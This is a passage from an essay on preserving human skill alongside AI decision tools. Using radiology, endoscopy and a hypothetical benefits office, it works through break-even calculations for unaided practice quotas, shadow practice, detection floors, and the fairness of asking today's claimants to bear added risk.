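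Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This would give radiologists some unaided practice without reducing accuracy, because they would decide the cases where their own judgment was useful. But they would get less practice as the AI improved. They would also see few of the cases that are easy for the AI, which they would have to read in an outage.

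These findings come from older AI. The X-ray software dates from 2019, and most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. But newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may be off.

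Some ways of combining people and AI do much better than the average. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI while doing far fewer readings, but the trial did not test the AI alone. However, Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI made customer-support agents more productive on average but slightly lowered the quality of the most skilled agents' work.

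### How many days of outage would pay for a quota

These experiments measured immediate performance. An office might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary days if keeping staff in practice prevented enough errors during outages.

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 claims a day and has enough trained people to decide them all by hand if the software fails. It sets an unaided case quota of 5 percent, so caseworkers decide that share of claims without the software. Caseworkers get 10 percent of claims wrong, and the software gets 6 percent wrong. Without the quota, caseworkers would get 18 percent wrong in an outage, so practice lowers their error rate in an outage by 8 percentage points.

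On an ordinary day, caseworkers decide 500 claims under the quota and get 50 wrong. The software would have got 30 wrong, so the quota causes 20 extra errors. On a day when the software is down, the quota prevents 800 errors, as many as it causes in 40 ordinary days. It therefore breaks even if the software is down for 1 day in 41, or roughly nine days a year.

More generally, write s for the share of claims in the quota, h for the caseworkers' error rate, a for the AI's, and b for the reduction in errors during outages. The quota breaks even when the share of claims that arrive during outages is:

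s(h − a) ÷ [s(h − a) + b]

If the software improves to a 1 percent error rate on claims, the quota causes 45 extra errors on an ordinary day. The break-even failure rate rises to about 5.3 percent of days, or nineteen days a year. Practice therefore adds more errors on ordinary days as the software becomes more accurate, even if the software fails as often as before.

The example assumes that every error does equal harm, that claims arrive evenly through the year and that the practice works. Changing one assumption at a time, with the software's error rate at 6 percent, gives very different results:

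| Change to the example | Break-even share of claims | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4% | 9 |
| An error in an outage does twice the harm | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| A quota of 1% preserves as much skill as one of 5% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Staff can decide only 8% of claims in an outage | 24% | 87 |
| Required review replaces the quota and adds 1 point of error to every claim | 11% | 41 |

The size of the quota matters a lot, but nobody knows how small an effective quota could be. Staff numbers matter even more. The office with only 20 caseworkers can decide 800 claims a day, so its practice prevents 64 errors on each day of outage instead of 800. A quota there is hard to justify by accuracy alone unless the office first decides the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

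Required review can reduce accuracy more than a quota does because it affects every claim. If review raises the error rate by one percentage point, it causes 100 extra errors a day, five times as many as the quota. This comparison also favors review by assuming that it preserves skill as well as the quota does. But if caseworkers catch more errors than they introduce, review reduces total errors even if there are no outages. Caseworkers who approve decisions without checking them don't reduce accuracy, but they get almost no practice.

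Practice may also preserve less than 8 points. The Polish endoscopists' detection fell even though they worked unaided on nearly half their cases. Outages can't justify a quota that preserves no skill, however often they happen.

An office also needs to know the error rates of its staff and its software, and reviewing can hide both. De Véricourt and Gürkan, cited by Singh and colleagues, argue that bias in how people verify a machine's output can keep them from learning whether it is better than they are. Testing staff and software separately would measure both rates.

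### Letting the more accurate answer stand

An office can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by keeping practice decisions separate from the ones it sends out. A caseworker decides a claim from the file without seeing the software's answer. The office records her decision but sends the claimant the software's, so the claimant is no worse off and the practice uses only staff time.

At 12 minutes a claim, 500 practice claims a day would take 100 hours, the full working day of 12 or 13 caseworkers. The claims would take just as long if the caseworkers' decisions counted, so not using those decisions avoids the loss of accuracy without adding to wages. Much less practice might be enough. One claim a day would take each caseworker 12 minutes. The radiologists in Agarwal's study, who averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, could read four X-rays in that time.

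Comparing their answers with the software's gives caseworkers feedback, though some of it will be wrong. Suppose each claim has a yes-or-no answer, and caseworkers err on 10 percent of claims and the software on 6 percent, independently of each other. They would disagree on 14.8 percent of claims, and the caseworker would be right in more than a third of those.

The office could have a senior caseworker re-examine the claims on which caseworkers and the software disagree. There would be 74 of these in a day's 500 practice claims, and a reviewer who was always right would correct 27 of the software's 30 errors, so practice would improve accuracy. The real gain would be smaller, because people and software often get the same claims wrong and senior caseworkers make mistakes too.

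A developer can similarly write her own fix for a fault while the AI's better one goes into the product. It is harder for an endoscopist to examine a patient twice, but the software could hide its marks until she had finished inspecting a stretch of bowel. She would practise unaided and could go back for anything she had missed, though the examination would take longer.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that systems that assign work should sometimes accept "minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI. It also proposes asking experts to give detailed reasons for a judgment, or to say in advance how it might fail. For junior staff, the system would choose tasks at the edge of each person's ability and withdraw the AI's help as they improve. This might teach more per hour than reviewing a random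 5 percent of cases, but Tomašev and colleagues have not tested it. If an AI did the same tasks in parallel and its answers were the ones used, the practice would take extra time but not reduce accuracy.

### Practice with nothing at stake

People may not try as hard when their judgment doesn't affect the outcome. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, and many who had got used to AI help skipped problems. A caseworker with a long queue might treat practice claims the same way.

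Agarwal's experiment is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that professionals can make a proper effort on cases that no longer matter, at least for a while. The radiologists read old X-rays, so no patient depended on their readings, yet they were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. But Agarwal and colleagues measured how well radiologists performed during a paid study, not how much they learned or whether they would still try after years of such practice.

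Real consequences do not guarantee effort. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for tax reports and still stopped checking them. The Polish endoscopists were treating real patients on the days they worked unaided, and reduced effort is one of the likelier explanations for their results. Good feedback may improve practice more than high stakes do, though no study has compared the two for this purpose.

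If caseworkers did start making less effort, the office could use a random one in twenty of their practice judgments as the actual decision, without telling them which, so that any judgment might count. In the example with 500 practice claims a day, 25 people would receive a caseworker's decision, and the office would make one extra error a day instead of 20.

### How good the AI is and how often it works

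Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). In their two-period model, all workers are less productive than the AI. Engaging them more, through deeper review or hands-on work, lowers output in the first period but leaves them more skilled in the second.

If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm values their future skill only for the times when the AI fails. A more reliable AI makes those times rarer, so the firm engages workers less. A more capable AI doesn't change how much skill the firm wants them to have, because the added capability helps only while the AI is working.

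This seems to contradict the break-even example, in which a more accurate AI made practice harder to justify. The results differ because the example fixes the benefit of practice at 8 points, while in the model a worker gains more skill from engagement the further she is behind the AI. A wider gap therefore increases the accuracy lost by engaging her and the skill she gains in equal proportion, and the two cancel out. It is a strong assumption that workers further behind gain more, since a caseworker would not obviously learn more from an hour's work just because the software had improved.

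Reliability also affects how much engagement a worker needs to keep her skill steady. The required level, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set the rate at which skill erodes at 0.3 and the rate of learning at 0.5. A worker then needs an engagement level of 0.57 if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, but 0.92 if it fails 5 percent of the time. A more reliable AI gives her fewer failures to practise on, so she needs more engagement when the firm has less reason to provide it. Singh and colleagues also cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who argue that motivating people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable.

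The results change when workers can choose between two firms that pay the same wages, because they prefer the one that will build their skills:

| Change in the AI | Effect on engagement if workers cannot leave | Effect if workers can change firms |
|---|---|---|
| Better output when it works | None | More engagement |
| Fewer failures | Less engagement | More or less, depending on the starting point |

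Competition for staff can therefore give firms a reason to keep people in practice even without outages. But workers take their skills with them when they leave. In one example in the paper, two identical firms behave differently. One engages its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other does not engage them at all and earns 7.732, because it later benefits from skills that workers built at the first firm. If real firms behave this way, there is a case for an industry-wide rule, since a firm that keeps its workers in practice would earn less than one that doesn't. Singh and colleagues chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example is not evidence of how often it does.

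### What a detection floor adds to the bill

Gan and Gan find that a better AI does reduce practice, because in their model people also help to find errors while the automated checker works. Their simulation shows how much practice each organisation keeps and how far detection recovers during an outage:

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected while it works | At the start of an outage | After five periods |
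|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% |

Over a long simulated history in which the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the worst checker. During outages, however, the first misses 41.3 percent and the second 23.0 percent. An organisation that cares only about its total cost could sensibly accept the higher miss rate during outages.

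A regulator might not accept it, and might instead set a detection floor. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always having enough skill to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. The costs below include maintaining skill and the harm from missed errors, in arbitrary units per period:

| Checker | Cost without the floor | Extra cost of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
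| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

In this simulation, the floor adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. The other two organisations would keep enough skill without it. Even with the floor, the organisation with the best checker has costs of 0.807, about a third less than the one with the intermediate checker. An organisation could therefore adopt the better tool, keep its people competent and still have lower costs.

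These figures come from a simulation whose parameters favour keeping skill. A real office would probably replace software that was down for a fifth of the year. If outages were rarer, the organisation would choose to keep less skill, so requiring the same minimum level of skill would presumably reduce accuracy more.

The length of outages matters as well as their total. With the intermediate checker, Gan and Gan put the value of a first unit of skill at 2.46 if an outage in one period does not affect the chance of one in the next. If outages tend to persist, the value is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation that faces long outages therefore has less reason to train people beforehand and much more reason once an outage has begun, but training that starts then is too late to help with the first decisions.

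An organisation can meet a modest detection floor with less loss of accuracy by accepting more false alarms during an outage. For the organisation with the best checker, raising false alarms from 5 to 20 percent of sound work increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. That is enough for this floor but far below 90 percent.

Organisations have even less incentive to preserve skill when other people bear the harm. In the simulation, an organisation with the intermediate checker detects 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage if it bears only 30 percent of the harm, and 50 percent if it bears all of it. A benefits office is likely to be in this position, since a claimant who is wrongly refused suffers far more than the office does. A floor would then leave the office worse off, even if claimants gained.

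### When to let a skill go

Some skills are not worth the added errors that come with keeping them in practice. If the office's software gets 1 percent of claims wrong and is down for only two days a year, a 5 percent quota would cause about ten times as many errors as it prevented. Practice that leaves the software's decision in place would avoid those errors but might still be a poor use of staff time.

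Nabil Chehade once worried that younger surgeons could not perform open abdominal surgery. The operation became less necessary as newer technology improved, but by his account this took 15 or 20 years, and a patient with a serious complication early in that period still needed a surgeon who could perform it. His example supports dropping a skill once it is no longer needed, which may be long after the new technology arrives.

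Hospitals could easily have made the opposite mistake and stopped training radiologists too soon. Agarwal and colleagues quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years. Tanner reports that Theo Zanos of Northwell Health told a Newsweek event that the radiologist shortage is now worse than ever. Following Hinton's advice would have made that shortage worse, and reversing the decision would have been slow because radiologists take years to train.

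The time needed to relearn a skill should therefore matter as much as the chance of needing it. An office that keeps a useless skill wastes some hours every week but can stop at any time. AccComp lost a useful skill without noticing and needed about two years to recover. An office can also keep the skill in a small team, if that team could handle the urgent cases, or rely on a second model that is unlikely to fail at the same time. It is safer to reduce practice in stages and test people after each stage than to abandon it when the software first outperforms them.

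People may also improve the results while the AI is working. In the bird experiment, they raised the AI's accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. Letting a skill like that lapse would lower accuracy every day, even if there was never an outage.

### Worse decisions now for better ones later

When people can only practice by making real decisions, someone today faces a greater risk of a wrong decision so that someone else can have a better one later. In the first version of the invented example, a claimant in the quota has a 10 percent chance of a wrong decision instead of 6 percent, and she may get nothing in return.

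Eric Poon of Duke Health gave a personal reason for accepting some obligation to future patients: "I want great clinicians to take care of me when I am old." People who expect to need care again have a reason to let doctors practise on them now. Someone who claims a benefit every year has the same kind of reason, because they might one day apply during an outage. That reason is much weaker for someone who will apply only once, on a day when the software is working.

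A random quota is easier to defend than one that staff fill as they choose. A 5 percent quota raises an applicant's chance of an error by 0.2 points on an ordinary day and lowers it by 8 points in an outage. If outages are common enough that the quota lowers her overall risk, an applicant who doesn't yet know when she will apply has good reason to accept it. This argument fails if the office fills the quota mainly with people who are unlikely to complain, because they would bear most of the added risk while everyone shared the benefit.

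How easily an error can be corrected also matters. A claimant can appeal against a refusal and may receive the money later, but an adenoma that an endoscopist misses may become cancer before the next examination. The office could exempt claims from people with no other income, for whom even a short delay is serious. But caseworkers would have to decide those claims first in an outage, so exempting them would leave caseworkers out of practice where mistakes do the most harm. The office could avoid this problem by letting caseworkers judge those claims for practice while the software's decision stands.

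Asking claimants for consent is fairer to them but may not produce enough practice. A well-informed claimant who wants the best decision today should refuse, and the people left in the quota might be those who did not understand the choice. But if the office gives up practice, claimants in the next outage will get worse decisions, and nobody can ask for their consent because nobody knows who they will be.
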